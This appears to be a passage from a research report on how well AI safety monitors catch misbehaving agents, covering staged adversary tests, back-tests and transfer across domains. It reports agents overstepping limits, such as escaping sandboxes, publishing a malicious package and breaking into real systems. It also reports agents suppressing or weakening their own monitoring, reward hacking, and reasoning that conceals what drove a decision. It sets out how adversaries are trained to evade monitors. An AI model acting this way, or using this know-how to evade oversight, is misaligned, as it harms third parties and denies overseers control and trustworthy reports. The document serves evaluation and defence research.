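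If the miss rate is still rising when the budget runs out, more of the same effort would probably have raised it further. A plateau is harder to interpret. The GPT-5.4 monitor's miss rate barely rose over the retrained adversary's last 5,400 practice attempts. Over the same stretch, the miss rate of a monitor built on Qwen, which had supplied some of the training feedback, rose from 13.8% to 20.4%. The adversary was still improving, but perhaps only in ways specific to the monitors that supplied its feedback. If the GPT-5.4 monitor had supplied feedback too, its miss rate might have kept rising.

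Developers already publish curves showing how jailbreak resistance changes with the number of attempts. OpenAI reports how often Astra resists all *n* attempts by an adaptive attacker, for increasing values of *n*, so a single successful attempt counts as a failure for the model. The same format would suit monitors, with the testers' spending on the horizontal axis and a separate line for each kind of adversary.

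## Do staged attempts resemble the misbehaviour a monitor must catch?

Even if testers have found the strongest adversary, they know only how well the monitor catches the attempts they staged. The company wants to know how well the monitor will catch misbehaviour that nobody staged. Griffin and colleagues name three differences between the two: the staged transcripts are off-policy, the environments are artificial, and the testers chose the harm.

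### Where staged attempts differ from real ones

A transcript is off-policy if the deployed model didn't produce it while acting under its deployment instructions. Retraining the adversary or rewriting its transcripts makes them off-policy, but so does telling the unchanged model to do harm. Testers replace that instruction with an ordinary request before the monitor reads the transcript. The transcript then appears to show an agent turning to sabotage by itself, although the model might never have written that text without the harmful instruction.

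Such a transcript can be extremely unlikely in deployment. If each token were only 1% less probable under the ordinary instructions, a 10,000-token transcript would be more than 10<sup>43</sup> times less probable. Testers could in principle correct for this by giving more weight to the transcripts that the deployed model is more likely to write, but with ratios this extreme, one or two transcripts would get nearly all the weight.

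An improbable scenario can still be a useful test. A monitor that recognises the removal of a security rule may recognise it whatever led the agent to remove it. But the test can mislead if the monitor reacts to something present only in the staged transcripts or only in the real ones.

Testers would rather collect misbehaviour from the model under its deployment instructions than stage it. But alignment tests already try to provoke such misbehaviour before release, and a model that passes them has produced few examples. Any examples testers do find still come from a test environment.

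Tests have to be safe and are usually shorter and tidier than real work, so they can miss some misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. When OpenAI gave employees limited access to it, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not captured. Earlier models gave up when a sandbox blocked them, but this one once spent an hour looking for a way out and found it, so a 20-minute test would have ended before anything went wrong. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research calls it "very difficult" to make sure that results mean much outside the settings tested.

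A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, as Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reported, so even transcripts produced without harmful instructions may not be typical of deployment. It isn't obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test, because OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to reasoning about how testers would judge them respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests.

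Testers also choose the side task, whereas real agents pick their own harms or blunder into them, including some that few testers would think to stage. For example, OpenAI's long-running model escaped its sandbox to publish a research result. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, but it followed instructions in the benchmark it was working on to submit them publicly on GitHub.

The two OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring had no side task either. According to Help Net Security, one had been asked not to post in Slack while it searched there. It first concluded that the request didn't cover automatic safety alerts, then reversed that conclusion and had them suppressed. The other agent started with the rule that it must never disable the monitor, but it loosened the wording when it passed the job to a subagent, and both then treated the looser wording as permission.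 Testers could easily write a side task about disabling a monitor, but a model given that task would not need to persuade itself that it had permission.

### Traces of the test

Test instructions can leave traces, or artefacts, in a transcript even after testers remove the instructions themselves. An adversary given a "main task" and a "side task" tends to use those words in its reasoning. The monitor can't see the instructions, so the agent appears to be completing a side task that nobody requested. Griffin and colleagues found that monitors' explanations of their verdicts often quoted the phrase "side task". The phrase can also appear in code comments or variable names, so a monitor that sees only actions may benefit too.

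Avoiding those two words solves only part of the problem, because models also pick up the words testers use to describe the harm. An adversary told to "exfiltrate" a file is more likely to use that word, which engineers seldom use when they mean "copy". Removing every such word and its synonyms would be much harder.

The usual statistics don't reveal this problem. The agents that produced the harmless transcripts never had a side task, so the telltale phrase won't normally appear in those transcripts. If it appeared in every harmful transcript and in no harmless one, a monitor that looked only for that phrase would have perfect recall and no false positives, but would be useless in deployment.

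Testers can use the monitor's explanations to estimate roughly how much leaked phrases inflate its recall. Suppose it flags 95 of 100 attacks, and its explanations for 30 of those cite only a leaked phrase. If the phrase made no difference to the other 65 verdicts, recall without it would be between 65% and 95%, depending on how many of the 30 the monitor would have flagged for another reason. This estimate relies on the monitor's explanations, which aren't always a reliable guide to why it reached its verdicts. Running the monitor again on copies of the attacks without the phrase would narrow the range.

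Other traces make attacks harder to catch. In Griffin and colleagues' tests, the attacking agent sometimes treated the harmful goal as another request from the user. Because the testers had hidden the instruction from the monitor, the agent seemed to be obeying an order that didn't exist. The monitor sometimes let this pass, either attributing the behaviour to an instruction that only the agent could see or treating it as an honest mistake by an agent that had imagined the instruction. This weakness matters outside the test mainly if deployed agents often imagine instructions.

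Griffin and colleagues therefore can't say how much the mismatch changes the miss rate, or whether it raises or lowers it overall, so a developer can't correct for it by adding a few percentage points to be safe. Removing all the known traces of staging doesn't make a transcript realistic either, since real misbehaviour may have features that no tester has thought to include.

### The Mythos 5 incident

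The best-documented example of such a feature comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model attacks a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it with a connection.

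Mythos 5 reached the real internet by its 30th action. It soon set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, to get the fictional company's computers to install it. It spent most of the session trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. After about 1,400 actions it published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the session ended while Mythos 5 was preparing another.

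In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. At one point it wrote that PyPI's protections looked like the real internet. In the next step it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them for part of the exercise. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to hide evidence of its actions.

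Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the incident. One was an offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards and is designed mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also unusually reckless behaviour. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the reasoning, and about 50% when it had only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. The claim that everything was simulated had led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed.

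These percentages are shares of the actions flagged in one run, so they don't measure recall. In a run of nearly 1,900 actions, 1% is about 19 flags, which might be enough to alert someone if the company followed up every flag. But Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

The jump to 50% doesn't mean that monitors should ignore reasoning. Hacking exercises consist largely of attacks, so a monitor that sees only actions might flag many legitimate runs, and Anthropic's comparison didn't measure those false alarms. In another of the incidents, an internal research model attacked outside systems that it took for part of its exercise, then recognised a real company and stopped. The same offline monitor would have flagged that run, probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning.

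Anthropic also tested the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The two systems had trouble with different incidents:

| Incident | Offline monitor, with reasoning | Auto-mode classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 published a malicious package while calling the internet simulated | Flagged about 1% of actions, probably a miss | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
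| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, which it assumed was part of the exercise | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% of actions |
| The internal research model broke into an outside system | Would have flagged it, thanks to the model's own remarks | Would have blocked 7% of actions |

A company that ran both would have had a reasonable chance of noticing all three, although Anthropic didn't use auto mode in cybersecurity evaluations because it flags too much there.

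### False reasoning that nobody wrote to deceive

In July, Anthropic said roughly that Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, but it later decided that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own account. When its researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool output by itself, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified only about 1% as such evidence.

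Other experiments support this. The researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the system was real. The model then said that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Readings of the model's internal activity weakly suggested doubts that it hadn't written down.

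However, Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. Most plausibly, it leaned towards whatever conclusion let it continue the task, which is neither an honest mistake nor a plan to fool a monitor.

A monitor reads the same words whether a model is deliberately hiding its misbehaviour or believes its own false account, but the difference matters a lot for test design. A model told to hide its misbehaviour knows what it is doing and has to avoid revealing it, so a careful monitor may notice a gap between the reasoning and the actions. A model that has convinced itself has much less to conceal, and its account can be detailed, consistent and wrong. To catch it, the monitor has to check the model's claims against what its tools returned and disagree with it about the facts. A test built around deliberate hiding may never require the monitor to do that.

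This kind of misbehaviour is also hard to stage, because in a test environment the claim that everything is simulated is true. Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario on an imitation internet, and the model did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In all of those runs it had correctly decided that the environment, or at least the people in it, was fake. If a monitor reads such a transcript and concludes that no real system is at risk, it is hard to count that as a miss. Testers would have to give the monitor the same mixed evidence it would have in a real case, and decide beforehand which verdict the evidence supports.

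The reconstruction shows that testers can obtain this sort of reasoning without ordering a model to commit sabotage. But they knew what to build only because of the incident. Anthropic had never before tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

### What would make a staged result count

A miss rate measured on staged attempts is evidence about deployment only if a legitimacy argument connects the two. Griffin and colleagues note that evaluators rarely make this argument explicit.

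Without such an argument, a reader can't choose between conflicting results. Griffin and colleagues' miss rates ranged from under 1% to 23% on the same tasks. Anyone who prefers the low figure has to explain why a plainly instructed agent is a better model of real misbehaviour than a carefully revised transcript. Even if the miss rate were the same for every adversary, the developer would still have to argue that real misbehaviour is no harder to catch than anything an adversary could produce.

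The most common argument for using staged attempts is that they are a conservative test. Testers make the monitor's job harder than they expect it to be in deployment, for example by letting the adversary read the monitor's instructions and practise for weeks. If the monitor still catches nearly everything, they conclude that it will work against real agents, which have fewer advantages.

This argument can fail whichever way the test comes out. Suppose testers give the adversary a lot of help and the monitor misses 20% of the attacks. The company can reply that no deployed agent would have so much help, and each extra advantage makes that reply more convincing. If the testers then give less help and the monitor misses 1%, nobody can show that the test was harder than deployment. Traces of the instructions may have made the attacks easier to catch, and this effect may have outweighed the remaining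 help.

A company learns nothing from its tests if it accepts every low miss rate and explains away every high one. It could avoid this by agreeing beforehand which advantages are fair and what miss rate would delay deployment. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* proposed having a judge decide what is fair. That would make a high miss rate harder to dismiss, but it wouldn't show that a mild test was conservative, because a judge can rule only on differences between staged attempts and real misbehaviour that somebody has thought of.

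Defenders of conservative tests reasonably reply that they don't need to think of every difference between staged and real misbehaviour. Engineers test a cable at several times its working load without predicting each gust of wind, because the spare strength covers many things they haven't considered. Similarly, a monitor that catches nearly every attack by a well-informed, well-rehearsed adversary probably has some margin for the oddities of real agents.

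This reply needs the premise that the unknown differences make the monitor's job harder by no more than the generous assumptions did. Roughly,

deployment miss rate = measured miss rate − *g* + *a* + *u*

where *g* is the number of percentage points that the adversary's unrealistic advantages added to the miss rate, *a* is the number that traces of the test took off, and *u* is the number that real misbehaviour adds for reasons absent from the test. The test is conservative only if *g* is at least *a* + *u*. Testers can estimate *g* by repeating the test without the extra advantages, and part of *a* by removing the traces they know about. They can't estimate *u* from the test at all.

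The Mythos 5 incident suggests that *u* could be large. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of attacks by a strong adversary that tries to hide, but one in ten dangerous runs in deployment rests on a false belief that the monitor accepts, and it misses 99% of those. Even if it still misses only 2% of the other runs, its overall miss rate will be about 12%. More practice for the adversary wouldn't have exposed these misses, because it would only have made the adversary better at hiding.

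So the premise is most plausible where real agents would do the same thing as the adversary, but less skilfully. A conservative test can be fairly good evidence that a monitor will catch deliberate concealment by a model no more capable than the adversary, but it is much weaker evidence that the monitor will catch dangerous behaviour in general.

### Checking monitors against real behaviour

An alternative is to back-test a monitor by running it on the recorded behaviour of deployed agents. This removes all three mismatches for the agent that produced the records, because that agent acted under its real instructions and in its real environment, and nobody chose the harm in advance.

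Developers can test a monitor on past misbehaviour in two ways. They can give it a stored transcript, which preserves exactly what the agent did but can't show how the agent would have reacted if the monitor had interrupted it. Or they can rebuild the situation and run the agent again with the monitor in place. OpenAI did this for a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved in internal use. Its new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the agent logged in to other running machines without a good reason. But OpenAI points out that a rerun agent doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour, and a run in which it behaves well gives little evidence of whether the monitor would have caught the misbehaviour.

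In October 2026, OpenAI reported a back-test of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring switched on. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the announcement, notes that the company did the reconstruction itself and that no independent check has been published. OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but published no detection rates for any of these tests.

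The replay is good evidence that OpenAI has fixed a weakness it knew about, but weaker evidence that the system would catch the next incident, because OpenAI expanded the system in response to this one. The same caution applies to the blocking monitors Anthropic built after its own incidents, which they now catch reliably. Withholding some incidents from a monitor's designers would make the test fairer, but there are few incidents to spare.

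The small sample is also a serious problem. Anthropic tested its offline monitor on three incidents, and it would have caught two. Even if those three were a random sample of all such incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 1% to 91%.

The known incidents aren't a random sample, because somebody had to find them. Anthropic's first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a further set of transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That search began by looking for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, rather than for suspicious reasoning. This is a sensible way to build a test set for a chain-of-thought monitor, since it can find cases in which the reasoning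 would have persuaded the monitor that nothing was wrong, although it misses harms that leave no such sign.

Records also come from past models, so they are off-policy for a new one, which may write less, control its reasoning better or attempt different things. A company could instead collect records from the new model in a restricted setting before giving it wider access, but that setting differs from the intended one. Griffin and colleagues observe that, for the most dangerous kinds of attack, a company may have to judge its monitor before any real example exists.

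Catching misbehaviour as it happens avoids the problem of hindsight. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's models reached the internet from a training environment that should have been closed. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, Business Today reports, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Nobody had staged that escape, but it is only one example of successful detection.

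Staged tests and back-tests have different gaps, so comparing them can be useful. If a monitor catches 98% of staged attacks but only 70% of a reasonable number of recorded incidents, the staged attacks are probably too easy. Reading the missed incidents may show why, and testers can then build new staged attempts around what they find. OpenAI built tests from its long-running model's failures and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in production. That result is about the agent's behaviour rather than a monitor's catch rate, but it is some evidence that tests built from real incidents carry over to deployment.

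## Does a detection rate measured in one domain hold in another?

A company usually can't safely reuse the recall it measured in one domain for another, even if the monitor, its threshold and the agent stay the same. A company that has tested its monitor on infrastructure code may want to reuse the result for agents that train models, screen job applicants or answer medical questions, because building tasks and adversaries for each new domain takes a lot of work. But domains differ in how much of the misbehaviour shows in an agent's actions, and in whether the model has to write down the incriminating part of its reasoning. An adversary that does well in one domain may also do badly in another, which makes the monitor look better there than it is.

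### An overall rate averages unlike cases

A coding agent commits a reward hack when it passes the automatic check on its work without doing the work. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) published 3,632 recordings of such hacks from 331 command-line environments. By one measure, their monitor was only slightly worse at telling hacks from honest work when they removed the agents' reasoning. The chance that it rated a random hack as more suspicious than a random honest run fell from 0.97 to 0.92.

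In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) sorted 1,095 of these hacks by where the evidence was. About 77% were visible from the actions alone, for example because a command wrote the expected answer straight into the output file. In the other 23%, the commands looked legitimate, and a monitor that saw only the actions missed hacks that a monitor with access to the reasoning had caught. On that 23%, the catch rate fell from about 95% to between 4% and 11% when the researchers made the agent's stated intent look innocent without changing its actions. On a random sample of all the hacks, it fell only from 98% to 73%, because most of the sample was visible from the actions and the monitor still caught nearly all of those hacks.

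Overall recall weights the monitor's recall on each kind of case by that kind's share of the harmful transcripts. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of visible cases and 8% of the rest (invented figures). Its overall recall depends on the mix:

| Mix of harmful transcripts | Calculation | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| 77% visible, 23% not | 0.77 × 98% + 0.23 × 8% | 77% |
| 30% visible, 70% not | 0.30 × 98% + 0.70 × 8% | 35% |

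The monitor detects each kind of case at the same rate in both rows. But a company that measured 77% detection in one domain and assumed it held in the other would miss 65 of every 100 attacks there, instead of the 23 it expected.

The share of hacks that depend on the reasoning for detection varies with the kind of misbehaviour. In the same dataset, it was 34% for hacks that left work undone and 9% for hacks that tampered with something, such as a program the check relied on. With the invented recalls above, the monitor would catch about 67% of the hacks that left work undone and 90% of the tampering. A company worried about agents that quietly do poor safety research should therefore expect lower recall than one worried about agents that tamper with things.

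If testers publish recall for each kind of case, a company can estimate each kind's share of cases in its own domain and recalculate the average. It can't do this from the overall figure alone, because many combinations of recalls and shares produce the same average. The shares also depend on how testers classify cases. When Shiromani and Richter used different action-only monitors and false positive rates to decide which hacks were visible from actions alone, the reasoning-dependent share ranged from 9.7% to 43.7%. Across these settings, the catch rate on reasoning-dependent hacks fell by 82 to 94 percentage points.

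Making the stated intent look innocent reduced detection much less with live agents than with recorded hacks. Shiromani and Richter had three models attempt hacks on 27 tasks and describe their work innocently, with no feedback from the monitor. The models produced 127 hacks that passed the check without doing the work, and the monitor caught all of them. In 111 of these, the actions were clearly suspicious. When the researchers then altered the stated intent to look innocent, the monitor still caught all 111, along with 13 of the other 16.

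With so few cases, the true recall on the less visible hacks could be anywhere from about 54% to 96%. The threshold also helped the monitor. The researchers set it separately for each agent, using that agent's honest work, which scored close to zero, so even slight suspicion was enough for a flag. This produced a false positive rate of 8% for two of the agents and 26% for the third. At the higher threshold from the earlier experiment, the monitor would have caught only 5 of the 16 hacks. Current agents didn't produce anything like the fall to between 4% and 11% on their own, so that result is best read as a measure of how fragile the monitor can be. The averaging problem also appears in the live results, where the monitor's recall after the change was 98% overall but 81% on the hacks for which the reasoning mattered most.

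Reweighting assumes that recall on each kind of case stays the same in the new domain, which often isn't true either. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) combines eleven public datasets of reward hacking and tests several language models as monitors on six of them. For the four strongest monitors with complete results, recall was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two datasets of long, tool-using tasks than on the others. These two also differ from the rest in format, types of hack and how people labelled them, so it isn't clear which difference lowered recall. A company whose agents do long tasks in a different format therefore can't tell which of the two recall levels its own monitor would be closer to.

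### When does the reasoning have to reveal the behaviour?

If the actions look innocent, the monitor depends on what the model writes. The case for chain-of-thought monitoring rests partly on the idea that a model can't do a hard task without writing out some of its working. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind predicted that a monitor can use the written reasoning when the model needs it to do the task. They argued that the known failures of monitoring had occurred on tasks the model could do without its chain of thought, where the text may only justify an answer already reached internally. If they are right, a company could predict recall in a new domain from how hard the harmful tasks are.

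Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found this too simple. A model may need written reasoning for its task without needing it for the thing the monitor is looking for. They distinguish four levels of need, each of which includes the demands of the one above it in the table:

| What the model needs written reasoning for | Diagnosis, where the monitor looks for the influence of the patient's age | Programming, where the monitor looks for cheating |
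|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The case is easy enough to diagnose at once | Both the task and the cheat are simple |
| The answer | The model has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can then take age into account in one step | The model works out in writing that the task is too hard, then uses a cheat that needs no planning |
| The monitored property | Age tilts the written working in many places, though no step is mainly about age | The option of cheating affects the working throughout, though no step is mainly about cheating |
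| A sustained run of steps on the property | The model has to spend many steps in a row on age | The cheat is so complicated that the model has to plan it over many steps in a row |

Emmons and colleagues' experiments, in which monitoring worked almost perfectly, very likely belong in the bottom row. Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that monitoring becomes reliable there if the sequence of steps is long enough, except for models that control their reasoning well or have been under direct pressure to change it.

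### Measuring influence that a model doesn't mention

To test the levels above the bottom row, Bürger and colleagues needed to know how often a fact in the prompt influenced an answer, whether or not the reasoning mentioned it. They ran the model many times with the fact and many times without it, and calculated

score = min(1, articulation rate / *R*)

*R* = max(0, *p*<sub>11</sub> − *p*<sub>01</sub>) / *p*<sub>11</sub>

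Both probabilities are for one target answer, such as the correct diagnosis:

- *p*<sub>11</sub> is the probability that the model gives the target answer when the fact is in the prompt and the model reasons in writing.
- *p*<sub>01</sub> is the same probability when the fact is missing and the model still reasons in writing.
- *R* is the smallest share of the target answers given with the fact present that the fact must have influenced.
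- The articulation rate is the share of those same answers in which the written reasoning actively uses the fact. Another language model reads the reasoning and decides this.

Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly in 500 of 1,000 runs when the notes give the patient's sex, and in 400 of 1,000 when they don't. Then *p*<sub>11</sub> is 0.5, *p*<sub>01</sub> is 0.4, and *R* is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5, or 20%. At least 100 of the 500 correct answers must have depended on the patient's sex. If the reasoning uses it in 10 of the 500, the articulation rate is 2% and the score is 0.02/0.20, or 0.1. If the reasoning uses it in 150 of them, the ratio is 1.5 and the score is capped at 1.

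*R* is a minimum because the model may also have relied on the patient's sex in some of the 400 cases it could have diagnosed without it. If it relied on sex in all of them, the true share is 100% and the score of 0.1 should be 0.02. A low score is therefore fairly strong evidence that the reasoning leaves something out, but a high score is weak evidence that it doesn't. A model that listed every fact in the prompt as important would score 1, because false alarms don't lower the score. The method also assumes that good reasoning should mention any fact with a sizeable effect on the answer. To make this more plausible, Bürger and colleagues scored only facts that raised the probability of the target answer by more than eight percentage points.

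A separate test checked whether the model needed written reasoning to reach the target answer. The model counted as needing it if it gave that answer less than 1% of the time when it had to answer immediately. In that case, the written reasoning couldn't be a justification for an answer the model already had.

The clearest result comes from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about each patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and a field in the notes about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model almost never mentioned either influence in its reasoning, and both scores were close to zero.

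This showed that the model needed reasoning for the answer, but it might still have taken the patient's sex into account in a single step at the end. To check, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning the model had written without being given the fact, and added the fact only when the model settled on an answer. The patient's sex then had about 7% of its usual effect, and the thyroxine field about 14%. Most of the influence had therefore worked through the written reasoning, which puts these failures in the third row of the table, where the model needs the reasoning to process the fact but the text doesn't reveal it.

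The models in this study weren't trying to hide anything and hadn't been asked to. The tasks were harmless, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters, so the results don't directly show how well a monitor would catch a leading model planning sabotage. They do show that a hard task doesn't guarantee informative reasoning. For a company moving a monitor to a new domain, the difficulty of the harmful part matters more than the difficulty of the whole task. An agent probably needs many consecutive steps of reasoning to plan a long intrusion, but it may not need to reason at all about marking down certain job applicants or approving one change it should have rejected, even if the rest of its work is very demanding.

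Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think many do, but expect exceptions as companies give AI systems more high-stakes tasks, because a system with enough authority can do serious damage with a simple decision. Whether a given task requires written reasoning can also change from model to model, because newer models do more reasoning without writing it down.

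### The same test in different kinds of work

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) used the same basic design across several kinds of work, which makes differences between domains easier to see. The researchers added an irrelevant detail to a task, such as a remark that an airline had been criticised for its labour practices, and kept the cases in which the detail changed what the model did. A monitor then read the model's reasoning and judged whether the detail had influenced it. The monitor's task was unusually easy because the researchers told it which detail to look for.

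Across seven reasoning models, the monitor detected the influence in 16% of everyday choices between two options and in 93% of choices about which software library to use. When the models gave ratings, the monitor detected the influence in 83% of the affected conditions for essays, 54% for creative writing, 46% for job applications and 42% for medical urgency. A company that measured 93% on programming would greatly overestimate detection in hiring if it assumed the same rate there.

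Results for other models also vary by domain. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, had monitorability scores of almost 100% on legal and general knowledge tasks but only 32% to 38% on safety tasks. The model was not told to hide anything in either case.

Duzan and Stickland also ran a version in which they told the models to act on the detail and conceal that they had done so. Detection on the everyday choices rose from 16% to 62%, because the models tended to mention the instruction in their reasoning. Detection on programming barely changed, at 94%. A model told to hide what it did can therefore be easier to catch than one given no such instruction, and because the size of the difference depends on the domain, testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points.

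Detection rates vary partly with how much the model needs to reason. For some of the everyday choices, the researchers replaced the detail with a chain of facts that the model had to connect before acting. Detection rose from 12% to 51%. The same change made almost no difference for programming. Most models had to work through the chain in writing once it reached six links, but two of the strongest didn't have to until it reached fifteen.

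Ordinary deployment settings can affect the detection rate as much as the domain does. When Duzan and Stickland added the kind of instruction a developer might use to keep a model focused on practical considerations, the models' choices were almost as biased as before, but detection on the everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%. Two companies with the same agent, monitor and type of task could therefore have different detection rates because one had tried to make its agent less biased.

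These experiments measured how well monitors detect harmless influences, and the monitors usually read only the reasoning. A monitor that also sees an agent delete files would do better on sabotage. But these differences also mean that high recall on sabotage doesn't show that a monitor would notice biased judgements.

### Rankings carry over better than rates

However, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) offers some evidence that monitorability carries over between domains. The study measured it in two small models repeatedly during training. Versions that were easier to monitor on science questions were usually also easier to monitor on programming and general questions, which suggests that the same underlying trait affects all three. The pattern was weaker for mathematics.

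This correlation reflects whether the versions that score higher in one domain also score higher in the other. If every version scored 50 points lower on hiring than on programming, the correlation would be perfect, but the programming score would overestimate the hiring score by 50 points. A company could reasonably use such results to notice that a new version of its model has become harder to monitor in general, then measure the change in the domain it cares about.

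*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared action-only monitors on 2,000 artificial transcripts written by language models, then ran them on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in five software environments. Monitors that did well on the artificial transcripts generally did well in the environments too. A monitor chosen with the help of 1,000 transcripts from the environments was no better. But further tuning of monitors that were already good either made no difference to their performance in the environments or made it worse.

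Even the ranking of monitors can change if the domains differ enough. GPT-5 Nano was the weakest monitor overall in Quan and colleagues' comparison and raised far too many false alarms. But on the two datasets of long, tool-using tasks, it classified 83% of transcripts correctly, slightly more than any of the four stronger monitors with complete results. Training a monitor on one format can make its performance even less likely to hold in another. After Quan and colleagues trained a small model on free-form transcripts, it separated hacks from honest answers almost perfectly in that format but did slightly worse than chance on multiple-choice questions. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* similarly reports that standard language-model monitors do so well on existing tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them, but that they struggle on five new tasks. Methods trained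 on data for each of those tasks can do well.

### The same adversaries in a second environment

In a staged test, the adversary also has to adapt to the new domain. Griffin and colleagues, who varied the effort put into the adversary, reran their infrastructure adversaries on software development tasks from LinuxArena. Two monitors with the same instructions, one built on GPT-5.4 and the other on Qwen, read the same transcripts. The table gives their miss rates.

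| Adversary | Where the testers developed it | GPT-5.4, infrastructure | GPT-5.4, LinuxArena | Qwen, infrastructure | Qwen, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | Neither | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Tuned instructions, second round | Infrastructure | 6.4% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 36.8% |
| Retrained weights, final version | Infrastructure | 20.8% | 0.2% | 20.4% | 30.3% |
| Rewritten transcripts, largest budget | Each environment separately | 22.7% | 16.2% | 16.0% | 27.9% |

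On LinuxArena, the GPT-5.4 monitor caught almost everything that the instructed and retrained adversaries did. No version of the retrained adversary had a miss rate above 0.7%. Testers who used only these adversaries in the new environment would have reported recall above 99%, and might have concluded that the monitor was much better at overseeing software development than infrastructure.

The bottom row makes that conclusion doubtful. When the testers developed an adversary on LinuxArena itself, the monitor missed 16.2% of its attacks, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 24%. The interval for the same method on infrastructure, about 10% to 37%, covers almost all of that range, so there is little evidence of a difference between the two environments. The adversaries developed on infrastructure had probably learned what looks ordinary when an agent changes cloud settings, and much of that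 did not help them disguise changes to software.

This explanation isn't certain, because the bottom row uses a different method from the rows above it. Nobody tuned instructions or retrained a model on LinuxArena, and those methods might have stayed weak there even if someone had. But the 16.2% rules out 99% recall against every adversary the testers allowed. The failure of an adversary developed elsewhere is weak evidence about how one developed in the new environment would do.

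Compared with infrastructure, the Qwen monitor caught a smaller share of attacks on LinuxArena. If the adversaries had simply become clumsy there, it too should have caught more. It missed 36.8% of the successful attacks by the adversary with tuned instructions, while the GPT-5.4 monitor missed 0.2% of the same transcripts. The Qwen monitor also missed 8.3% of the attacks by the adversary with basic instructions, after catching all of that adversary's attacks on infrastructure. The testers had used feedback from a Qwen monitor to develop the tuned instructions and, for part of its training, the retrained adversary. What the adversaries learned may therefore still have worked against Qwen in the new environment but not against GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may also simply be much better at recognising this kind of attack in software.

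Moving to LinuxArena lowered one monitor's miss rate against the adversary with tuned instructions by about 6 percentage points and raised the other's by about 26, so LinuxArena isn't harder or easier for monitors in general. A company can't assume that the change it saw with one monitor will hold for another.

The 16.2% is an average too. The GPT-5.4 monitor missed 37% of the attacks that suppressed audits of automated workflows, 4% of those that deleted a model's weights, and none of those that gained extra privileges. If a company's agents could carry out only the first of these attacks, the relevant miss rate would be 37%.

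### What to check before reusing a rate

Reusing a rate is reasonable only if the testers keep the same monitor and set its threshold with harmless transcripts from the new domain. They should then check three things:

- *The mix of cases.* The share of misbehaviour that is visible from actions alone should be similar in both domains. If it isn't, testers can reweight the recall for each kind of case, after checking on at least a small sample that those recalls still hold. If nobody can estimate the new mix, the recall on the hardest kind is a safer figure than the average.
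- *The need for reasoning.* The harmful part of the task should require about as much written reasoning as it did in the original test. Testers can get a rough idea by having the model attempt that part without writing anything out. If it succeeds, a high recall from a domain where it had to plan in writing shouldn't carry over. If it fails, the reasoning may still leave out the relevant part, as it did in the thyroid diagnoses.
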